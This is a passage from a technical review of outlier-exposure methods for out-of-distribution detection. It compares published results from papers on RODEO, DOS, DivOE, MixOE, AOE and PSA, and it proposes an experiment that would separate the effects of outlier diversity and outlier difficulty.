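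Another experiment replaces Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise as the outlier pool for ALOE and for another robust detector, ATD. A CIFAR-10 model became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images. *RODEO* attributes the drop to the new pools' distance from CIFAR-10. But the new pools are also less varied than Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object categories, while the digit datasets have ten digits each. Their lack of variety could also explain the drop.

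The paper also tries to measure both properties with a single number:

FDC = log(1 + 10⁴ × density × coverage / FID)

FID measures the distance between the features of two sets of images. Density measures how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage measures how many real images have a generated image nearby. *RODEO* treats density and coverage as measures of diversity, and a high FDC as a sign that outliers are both near and diverse.

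FDC combines density, coverage and FID into one number, so it can't show which property helped. Density and coverage also depend on how closely the generated images resemble the real ones. If the real images are the ID images, varied outliers of a completely new kind would lower both scores, while an exact copy of the ID data would have an FID of zero and an infinite FDC. On CIFAR-10, mixing ImageNet with ID images gave a slightly higher FDC than ImageNet alone (3.34 against 3.21) but a much lower AUROC (59.4% against 87.3%).

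### Removing concepts from generated street scenes

Generated outliers let researchers remove kinds of object deliberately. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors that must find unknown objects in photographs of roads, not just classify a whole image. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90, including penguins, sofas and tyres. An image generator inserted these objects into real street scenes, and another model checked the results and drew a box around each object. The researchers then trained detectors with one extra class for unknown objects.

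Twenty of the 90 concepts also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 in one experiment and 20 concepts that do not occur there in another. They measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and placing accurate boxes around them; higher is better. The table shows the results for one detector, DINO-DETR, along with a separate test that kept all the concepts but used fewer of the altered scenes:

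| Training outliers | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 concepts | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Without 20 concepts found in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 other concepts | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |
| All concepts, 70% of the altered scenes | 48.1% | 25.5% | 31.0% |

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues provides little evidence that diversity mattered for this detector beyond the number of outliers. They attribute the losses to lower diversity, but removing 20 concepts also removed about 18% of the outliers, from 15,604 to roughly 12,850. Using 30% fewer altered scenes with the full list of concepts caused losses of a similar size.

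Comparing the two removals is cleaner, because both took away 20 concepts and almost the same number of outliers. On RoadObstacle, removing relevant concepts lowered performance by 1.5 points, and removing irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.4. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.1 points there, so the difference is probably real. Nine of the relevant concepts were kinds of road debris, which is what that test set contains. This suggests having the right kinds of outlier helps more than having many kinds. On LostAndFound, runs varied by about 1.2 points, so the difference there could be due to chance.

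A second detector, Grounding DINO, showed the opposite pattern. Removing the relevant concepts lowered its score on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%, and removing the irrelevant ones instead lowered it to 25.1%. This detector seems to depend on the range of concepts or the number of outliers, not on relevance.

Labelling errors had a much greater effect than the range of concepts. DINO-DETR scored 20.0% on RoadAnomaly when Ilyas and colleagues left the objects from the 20 relevant concepts in the scenes unlabelled, and 25.8% when they removed the objects. On RoadObstacle, it scored 1.3% with the original, loose boxes around the outliers and 46.9% with corrected boxes. An experiment that adds new kinds of outlier with poor labels could easily make variety look harmful.

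None of these tests measured how difficult each concept was for the detector. A penguin in the road may be easier to recognise as unknown than a piece of cardboard, so removing concepts could raise or lower the average difficulty.

### Near and unrelated outliers in text

The same choice arises in text classification. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to recognise what a user wants, such as checking a bank balance, and to reject requests outside its list of known intents. Training uses two sources of outliers, with 500 examples from each per epoch by default.

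The method creates synthetic outliers by mixing the features of sentences from two different known intents, with a mixing weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It takes other outliers from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of general questions mostly unrelated to the known intents.

The mixtures lie between the known intents and are likely to be difficult. In a fifth of them, one intent contributes at least 90%, so some are almost identical to known requests but still have the label "outside the list". The general questions are likely to be easier, but they cover topics that no mixture of banking requests would cover.

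Comparing the two sources therefore doesn't isolate either property, because replacing mixtures with general questions would both make the outliers easier and extend them to new topics. Isolating difficulty would require near and far outliers that cover an equally wide range of topics, for example unfamiliar banking requests and unfamiliar travel requests with the same number of distinct intents in each group. Rashwan and colleagues train on both sources instead of choosing between them, much as DivOE keeps both altered and ordinary outliers.

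### Pruning a list of negative labels

Some detectors use words as outliers and need no training on outlier images at all. CLIP can score how well an image matches a piece of text, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of "negative labels" for other things. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, describe a common score of this kind:

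S(x) = sum over ID labels of exp(s/τ) / sum over ID and negative labels of exp(s/τ)

Here, s is the similarity between the image and a label, and τ controls how much the best matches count. If an image of a tractor matches the negative label "tractor" much better than "cat", "dog" or "horse", its score is low and the detector rejects it.

The NegLabel method takes its negative labels from a large dictionary and keeps only the words least similar to the ID class names, whereas ATOM prefers the most difficult outliers. NegLabel avoids words very close to an ID class because they may describe ID images and cause the detector to reject them. ATOM's parameter q exists for a similar reason.

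Adaloglou and colleagues tested how strict this pruning should be, with ImageNet as ID data and a large CLIP model. Keeping 40,000 words instead of NegLabel's usual 10,000 lowered average FPR95 on six test sets from 42.2% to 35.3%. On iNaturalist's plants, however, FPR95 rose from 2.5% to 6.8%.

The longer list is more diverse by Yao and colleagues' definition, because it contains the shorter one and adds new words. It is also more difficult, because the method ranks words by their distance from the ID classes, and each of the 30,000 added words is at least as close to those classes as any of the original 10,000. The longer list also has four times as many labels. The improvement is evidence against strict pruning, but it doesn't show which of these three changes was responsible.

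ClusterMine, proposed by Adaloglou and colleagues, groups the ID images into clusters, finds the dictionary word that best describes each cluster, and by default uses all the remaining words as negative labels. They report that large CLIP models don't need the negative labels to be pruned when the ID labels come from the dictionary in this way. ClusterMine's average FPR95 was 25.3%, better than NegLabel's, but it also replaces the official class names with its own labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

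### A design that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would fix the number of outliers and vary diversity and difficulty independently. Tiny ImageNet, with 200 categories and 500 training images in each, is about large enough to illustrate the idea. With a budget of 5,000 outliers, the experiment needs four training sets:

| | Easier outliers | More difficult outliers |
|---|---|---|
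| 20 categories | 250 images from each | 250 images from each |
| 200 categories | 25 images from each | 25 images from each |

The sets in each column should have the same distribution of difficulty scores. Taking the harder half of every category would not ensure this, because for a classifier of animals even an easy image of a wolf may be more difficult than the hardest image of a lamp. Matching the distributions may require a larger pool, since some categories won't have 250 images of the right difficulty. The experimenters would also have to remove near-duplicates of the ID data, which would otherwise collect in the difficult column.

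Difficulty changes as the network learns, so sets that match in difficulty at the start may not match after ten epochs. One solution is to rescore the pool before each epoch and redraw the images while keeping the categories fixed. The loss and the total weight on outliers should be the same in all four cases. Each narrow set also needs several versions with different categories, because any single choice of 20 categories might happen to resemble the novelty in the test.

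The experiment should report results for near and far novelty separately, using categories that appear in neither the pool nor the pretraining data. Jiang and colleagues' comparisons for DOS come fairly close to this design, but they did not test spreading outliers over clusters without also choosing difficult ones.

The scores should differ almost entirely between the columns if difficulty is what matters, and between the rows if variety is. The geometry in *RODEO* predicts instead that extra categories help much more in the difficult column, because distant outliers leave the boundary too loose in every direction. DivOE's results with r = 1 suggest that a network trained only on difficult outliers may do badly on far novelty however many categories they come from, so it would be useful to add a third column that mixes easy and difficult outliers.

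## How the methods compare, and against which kinds of novelty

Each method for selecting or making outliers beat its baselines in the paper that introduced it, but the papers used different pools, networks and test sets, and most of the test sets only test far novelty. Tests by other researchers are better evidence of whether wider coverage also helps detect novelty that the developers did not plan for.

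### The same baselines in different papers

OE and POEM serve as baselines in several papers with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Their FPR95 scores vary enormously:

| Tested by | Outlier pool | Network and training | OE | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues (POEM) | ImageNet-RC | DenseNet, 100 epochs | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues (DOS) | ImageNet-RC | DenseNet, 100 epochs | 10.0% | 6.9% |
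| Jiang and colleagues (DOS) | TI-300K | DenseNet, 100 epochs | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues (DivOE) | Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet, fine-tuned | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (DAL) | 80 Million Tiny Images | WideResNet, fine-tuned | 43.1% | 34.8% |

POEM's error is eight times as high in the third row as in the second, and the main difference between the two rows is the pool. Plain OE has a lower error in the second row than POEM has in any other row.

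POEM normally keeps 50,000 outliers out of 400,000 candidates, or one in eight. If it still keeps 50,000 when the pool is smaller, it takes one in six of the 300,000 images in TI-300K and half of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet, so it can hardly be selective.

The first two rows have the same pool, type of network and number of epochs, so the pool cannot explain the gap between them. Both scores in the second row are about half those in the first. POEM's scores differ by about eight points, while its standard deviation over repeated runs was 1.16, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups probably prepared the images or trained the networks differently.

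The comparison also depends on the test sets. In the DivOE tests, OE made almost no errors on iSUN and resized LSUN, which are two of the five sets in the average. On the other three, its average FPR95 was about 45%. Zhang and colleagues exclude resized LSUN from their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, because its images have obvious artefacts that make them trivial to detect.

Even the choice of network can outweigh the choice of method. *AOE* trained three networks on CIFAR-100 under one protocol and reports that OE's FPR95 on far novelty was 54.8% for ResNet-18, 52.3% for DenseNet and 36.3% for WideResNet. On near novelty, the three networks' FPR95 values were within two points of each other. Changing only the ResNet-18's detection score to energy lowered its far-novelty FPR95 to 50.6%, while changing it to RankFeat, another score computed from a trained network, raised it to 90.4%.

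Ranking methods across papers is unreliable. DOS with TI-300K (24.4%) and DivOE with Tiny ImageNet (24.8%) have similar error, but their OE baselines had 47.1% and 27.7%, respectively. DOS therefore cut its baseline's error by about half, while DivOE cut its own by only about a tenth. That doesn't prove that DOS is better, because DivOE had no room to improve on two of its five test sets.

A common benchmark reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For OE on near novelty in OpenOOD's ImageNet-200, Yao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 59.1%, and *AOE* reports 52.6%. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods.

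### Near and far novelty under one protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 tests OE and MixOE with a ResNet-18 on both near and far novelty. Jingyang Zhang led the work on both MixOE and this benchmark, so the benchmark isn't fully independent, but MixOE was probably rerun with care.

*AOE* adds DAL and DOE, the method that alters the network's weights, under the same protocol. MSP is an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. These are the average FPR95 scores:

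| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| OE | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| MixOE | 51.5% | 33.8% | 55.2% | 63.9% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
| DOE | 20.4% | 15.6% | 37.8% | 45.4% | 54.1% | 37.6% |
| DAL | 20.9% | 21.4% | 35.3% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 35.8% |

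(Another table in the paper lists 86.79% for MixOE on near novelty with ImageNet-200. This is probably a misprint, because the average in the same row fits 57.95%.)

The FPR95 scores may follow OpenOOD's definition, which counts OOD inputs as the positives, rather than the one stated in *AOE*, which counts ID inputs. The paper's CIFAR results for OE and MixOE appear to come from the OpenOOD benchmark. Using OpenOOD's definition would not affect comparisons within the table, but it is another reason not to compare these scores with those in other papers.

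On CIFAR-100, OE lowered the error by 24 points on near novelty but by only 4 on far novelty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the outlier pool, TIN-597, which contains ImageNet photographs of objects. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-novelty test sets, also consists of ImageNet photographs, though of other categories. The far-novelty sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which look different from the pool. For OE, similarity between the training outliers and the test images seems to have mattered more than how close the novelty was to the known classes.

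An outlier pool with 597 kinds of object did little to prepare the CIFAR-100 network for images that were not objects. Its AUROC on far novelty was 81.4%, compared with 82.4% for KNN, which uses no outliers.

The ImageNet-200 results are more discouraging. Even with a pool of 800 categories, OE improved on MSP by only about two points on near novelty and not measurably on far novelty. In OpenOOD's own run, OE's AUROC on far novelty was 89.0%, slightly below MSP's 90.1%. ASH, which like MSP needs no outliers, reached 93.9%. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that methods applied after ordinary training do better on large datasets, while special training does better on small ones.

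### MixOE and DAL away from their original tests

MixOE did worse than MSP in all six columns of the table. Zhu and colleagues also found that it did much worse than OE on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of about 35% compared with OE's 27.7%. But MixOE clearly beat OE on near novelty in its original tests with aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds.

The two sets of results are compatible if MixOE helps mainly when ordinary outliers don't cover the region near the known classes, as with the web photographs in the original tests. In the CIFAR tests on OpenOOD, the outliers already resemble some of the near novelty. Replacing them with mixtures also weakens the training signal, because the target confidence stays high for a mixture that is mostly an ID image. The datasets may also explain some of the difference, since the original tests fine-tuned networks on detailed photographs with few images per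 class, whereas CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and each class has hundreds or thousands of them.

But if this defence holds, MixOE is a method for specialised classifiers with distant outliers rather than a general way to widen coverage. Its benefit to classification also did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 75.1% with MixOE and 77.3% with ordinary training.

On near novelty for ImageNet-200, RegMixup, a form of Mixup that mixes only known images, had an AUROC of 84.1% in OpenOOD, against 82.6% for MixOE in *AOE*. Compared with ordinary training, RegMixup raised AUROC by 0.8 points when the detection score was MSP but lowered it by 3.0 points when the score was ASH.

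DAL's results are more mixed. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the far-novelty error from 54.8% to 47.3%, and DOE lowered it to 45.4%. Both methods train on a worst case instead of the outliers as they are, so this is some evidence that searching beyond the pool helps with images unlike anything in it. But both did worse than OE on near novelty. On CIFAR-10, DAL's far-novelty error was eight percentage points higher than OE's, and its classification accuracy was lower, at 93.0% compared with 94.6%.

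The training setup could explain DAL's bad result. *AOE* trains every model for 100 epochs with a high initial learning rate, whereas Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a network that could already classify the ID data. DAL's search for difficult features may work poorly while those features are still changing quickly. But a developer who wants protection against unplanned novelty also needs a method that tolerates changes in the training setup.

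None of these comparisons includes all four of DOS, DivOE, DAL and diverseMix. Of the four, *AOE* includes only DAL, and Shen and colleagues include only DivOE. In their ImageNet comparison, POEM and MixOE had worse FPR95 (67.8% and 70.1%) than OE (61.9%), while DivOE was still slightly better than OE. Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers and measures distances between normalised features, had an error of 49.5%.

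### Training on the wrong kind of outlier

Most benchmarks don't control how closely the outliers match the test novelty. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) deliberately introduced a mismatch. It used 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings, motion data and sound. Each dataset served in turn as the ID data, and the others supplied the novelty. Near novelty came from the same kind of measurement as the ID data, such as a different set of heart recordings, and far novelty came from another kind.

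When they tested near novelty, the training outliers were all far, and when they tested far novelty, the outliers were all near. The network therefore never trained on the kind of shift it would face. Their system, HyperTF, represents each series by its course over time and by its frequencies. During training, it pushes the features of outliers away from those of ID data. The table gives FPR95 with Mahalanobis++ as the detection score, for an archive of single-channel series (UCR) and one of multi-channel series (UEA):

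| Training | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| Outliers | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| Outliers with MixOE | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

Training on outliers of a different kind from the novelty being tested still helped in three of the four columns, most clearly for near novelty on UEA. Covering one kind of novelty can therefore help somewhat in detecting another. In the last column, training on near outliers worsened detection of far novelty.

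Lunardi and colleagues emphasise that MixOE lowered the error in that column from 4.21% to 3.03%, and conclude that more variety helps most when the outliers cover a narrow range. Compared with the first row, where training used no outliers, the improvement is only 0.27 points. The rest of the 1.18-point gain only undoes the increase in error that the outliers caused. MixOE changed the other three scores by less than 0.1 points. The results with KNN as the detection score follow the same pattern, so the damage is less likely to be specific to one score.

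The far outliers come from many kinds of measurement and the near ones from a single kind, so the far pool is also larger and more varied. This would fit the view that training on a varied pool generalizes better than training on a narrow one. But generalizing from far outliers to near novelty could also be easier than the reverse, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Plain OE did far worse in this setting. Its error was 72.6% on UCR's near novelty and 76.1% on UEA's, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for a network trained without outliers and scored with MSP. MSP generally works badly on these data, so this result is as much evidence about the detection score as about the outliers.

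### Learning the dataset instead of the class

A network trained to separate CIFAR images from other photographs could succeed by relying on sharpness, colour balance or traces of resizing, without learning anything about the images' content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (PSA) uses the SCOOD benchmark, which is designed to expose such shortcuts. SCOOD sorts its test images by what they depict. A photograph of a horse counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier even if it comes from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector that rejects everything from Tiny ImageNet will make many errors.

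On the CIFAR-10 version, training on outliers with OE gave worse results than training on CIFAR-10 alone. OE had an FPR95 of 50.5% and an AUROC of 88.9%, compared with 46.0% and 92.9% for the network trained only on CIFAR-10.

The result has two possible causes, because the outlier pool in SCOOD also contains unlabelled images of the known classes. OE trains the network to make uncertain predictions on all of these images, so the training targets for horses, for example, contradict each other. This is the near-duplicate problem from ATOM on a much larger scale. The network may rely on differences between datasets because they are the only way to fit both sets of targets.

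PSA cleans the pool during training. It first trains for 30 epochs on the labelled images and records their energy scores. It then adds an unlabelled image to the ID data, under its predicted class, if the image looks more typical of the known classes than 90% of the labelled images, and to the outliers if it looks less typical than 70% of them. PSA leaves out the rest and trains a network again on the final selection.

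PSA reached an FPR95 of 13.1%. This rose to 20.5% when PSA had to classify every image as ID or outlier, so leaving out the doubtful images helped. FPR95 was 29.0% when PSA kept the selected ID images but dropped the outlier loss in the second round of training. Outlier exposure therefore works well on this benchmark once the pool is clean, which suggests that contamination did much of the harm. PSA also discards many of the images that a difficulty-based rule would pick first.

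In one test, Shen and colleagues took both the ID data and the outliers from ImageNet, using 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. This removes most differences in style between the two. Their method, RecOE, learns one set of feature directions for ID data and another for outliers.

| Training data | Measure | OE | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with outliers from ImageNet-21K | FPR95 | 61.9% | 36.3% |
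| ImageNet, with outliers from ImageNet-21K | AUROC | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, with outliers from 800 others | FPR95 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, with outliers from 800 others | AUROC | 85.8% | 80.8% |

RecOE's lead in FPR95 shrank from 25.6 points to 5.6, and it fell behind OE in AUROC. Shen and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that RecOE does not depend only on a diverse pool such as ImageNet-21K. That reading is generous, because RecOE accepted fewer novel images at the FPR95 threshold but separated novel from known images less well than OE over the full range of thresholds. The number of ID classes also changed between the two settings, so the outliers may not be the only reason the lead shrank.

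Outlier pools such as ImageNet-21K can also overlap with the novel categories in tests on the full ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues left outlier training out of their ImageNet-1K benchmark because they found it hard to collect outliers that share no categories with the test images. One of their near-novelty sets, SSB-hard, comes from ImageNet-21K, so a detector trained on outliers from that collection may already have seen some of the categories that are supposed to be unknown. The test would then measure how well the detector recognizes familiar outliers.

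Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet-10 experiment is good evidence against the criticism that DOS learns to distinguish datasets instead of classes. The ID data and the outliers both came from ImageNet, and DOS still clearly beat random selection, so differences between sources cannot explain the gain.

### Known classes under new conditions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues against the whole approach. An ordinary classifier learns to tell known classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. In one example, a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

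This argument applies only partly to outlier exposure, which pushes the network to learn additional features. If the outliers include dogs or similar animals, the network must learn features that separate them from cats. The paper's deeper objection is that features that separate the known classes from one kind of novelty may not separate them from another.

In an experiment with a network trained on ImageNet, researchers kept only the 32 directions in feature space that best captured the variation in known images and one set of novel images. This improved detection of the kind of novelty in that set but worsened detection of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals. A network that learns from a narrow set of outliers could specialise in the same way.

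All of this could also support the case for diverse outliers, since a varied pool should force the network to keep many useful directions. The experiment used a fixed network and no training outliers, so it doesn't show how much variety would help. But OE failed on handwritten digits with a pool of 597 object categories, which suggests a limit to how much variety can help.

The paper's most practical objection is that accuracy on *known* classes fell by over 10% under changed conditions, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as the outlier pool. On ordinary test images, OpenOOD found almost no loss with the same type of network and the same pool (94.6% against 95.1%). A developer who checks accuracy only on ordinary images would therefore miss the problem.

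This may happen because the outliers differ from CIFAR photographs in style as well as content. The network may then learn to give low confidence to any image in an unusual style, so that a blurred or cartoon horse gets nearly equal probabilities for all classes and small disturbances determine the label. This might be acceptable in a system meant to pass unusual images to a person, but not in one that must keep working in fog or with a new camera. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K tests, most detectors' near-novelty AUROC also fell by more than 10% when altered images of known classes counted as ID, but those tests include no method trained on outliers.

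Being unsure about an image's class is also different from recognising something new. A photograph of a cat next to a dog should get about 50% for each class, so a detector with an MSP threshold of 0.70 would flag it as novel. ImageNet contains many images with several objects, and in the paper's experiments, methods based on the network's outputs separated such images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

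A reject class ("none of these"), as in DOS, can avoid this confusion, because the network can split its probability between cat and dog and give the reject class almost none. In the paper's test of the idea on CIFAR-100, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

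That test is extreme, since two categories can hardly represent everything else. DOS draws from pools with hundreds of categories or hundreds of thousands of web images, so one could fairly argue that the experiment shows what happens without diversity. That would still leave open what to do when the pool lacks the relevant kind of animal.

### Whether the training target is the bottleneck

*AOE* locates the problem in what the network learns from each outlier. Under OE, a zebra must get equal probabilities for cat, dog and horse, although it plainly resembles a horse more than a cat. The paper calls this over-softening. Its method divides the network's logits z by a temperature T above 1 and uses the resulting probabilities as the target:

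q = softmax(z / T)

Suppose the logits for horse, dog and cat are 3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, the softened target is 63%, 23% and 14%, which is less certain but keeps the order of the classes. One small training step on the logits reduces the gap between horse and dog by an amount proportional to 0.73 with OE's target and 0.33 with the softened one. The method learns T during training, with a term that pulls the softened probabilities towards equality. T settled between 1.5 and 2 for much of the training.

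The new target changes how quickly the network loses the resemblance more than it changes the final predictions. A prediction can equal its own softened copy only if all the logits are equal, so this target also eventually leads towards uniform probabilities.

The theoretical argument is weak. The paper gives an upper limit on the difference between the average ID score and the average OOD score, and argues that shrinking the gaps between an outlier's logits too far lowers this limit. Its formula implies the opposite. Let μ be the average gap between an outlier's two largest logits and v its variance. Apart from remainder terms, the outliers reduce the limit by

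g + g(1 − g)v/2, where g = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−μ))

With ten classes and v = 1, this is 0.32 for μ = 1 and 0.15 for μ = 0. Removing the gaps completely, as OE's uniform target aims to do, gives the best limit over the range the proof considers, so the case for softened targets rests on the experiments.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the method lowered far-novelty FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1%, but near-novelty FPR95 only from 30.7% to 30.1%. This is surprising because keeping the resemblance to known classes should matter most for near novelty. Targets with random probabilities, which carry no information about resemblance, lowered far-novelty FPR95 to 50.2%, about half of the full gain. On CIFAR-10, random targets didn't help with far novelty. The method's gain was also smaller with a WideResNet, where far-novelty FPR95 fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%.

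A developer can change both the target and the outliers. Adding the softened targets to DAL lowered its far-novelty error on CIFAR-100 from 47.3% to 41.6% and its near-novelty error from 35.3% to 32.2%. The combination had the lowest far-novelty error in that comparison, below that of either method alone. According to *AOE*, its targets become almost uniform when outliers have nothing in common with the known classes, so the method still needs a pool with some relevant images.

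### What a detector can see in text

Work on text also suggests that not every failure comes from missing outliers. Hofmann and colleagues studied language models that summarise BBC news articles. A common detector averages the features of all the tokens (words or parts of words) and measures how far this average lies from that of the training texts. On articles from another news source, CNN/Daily Mail, this detector had an FPR95 of 92.2%. AP-OOD, which gives some tokens more weight, reduced this to 12.9% without using any auxiliary outliers.

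They explain the failure with a small example. Each known text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each novel text has two tokens, with features near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens are all different, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). No choice of training outliers would help a detector that uses only these fixed averages, and a method such as DOS would put both kinds of text in the same cluster if it clustered them by average features.
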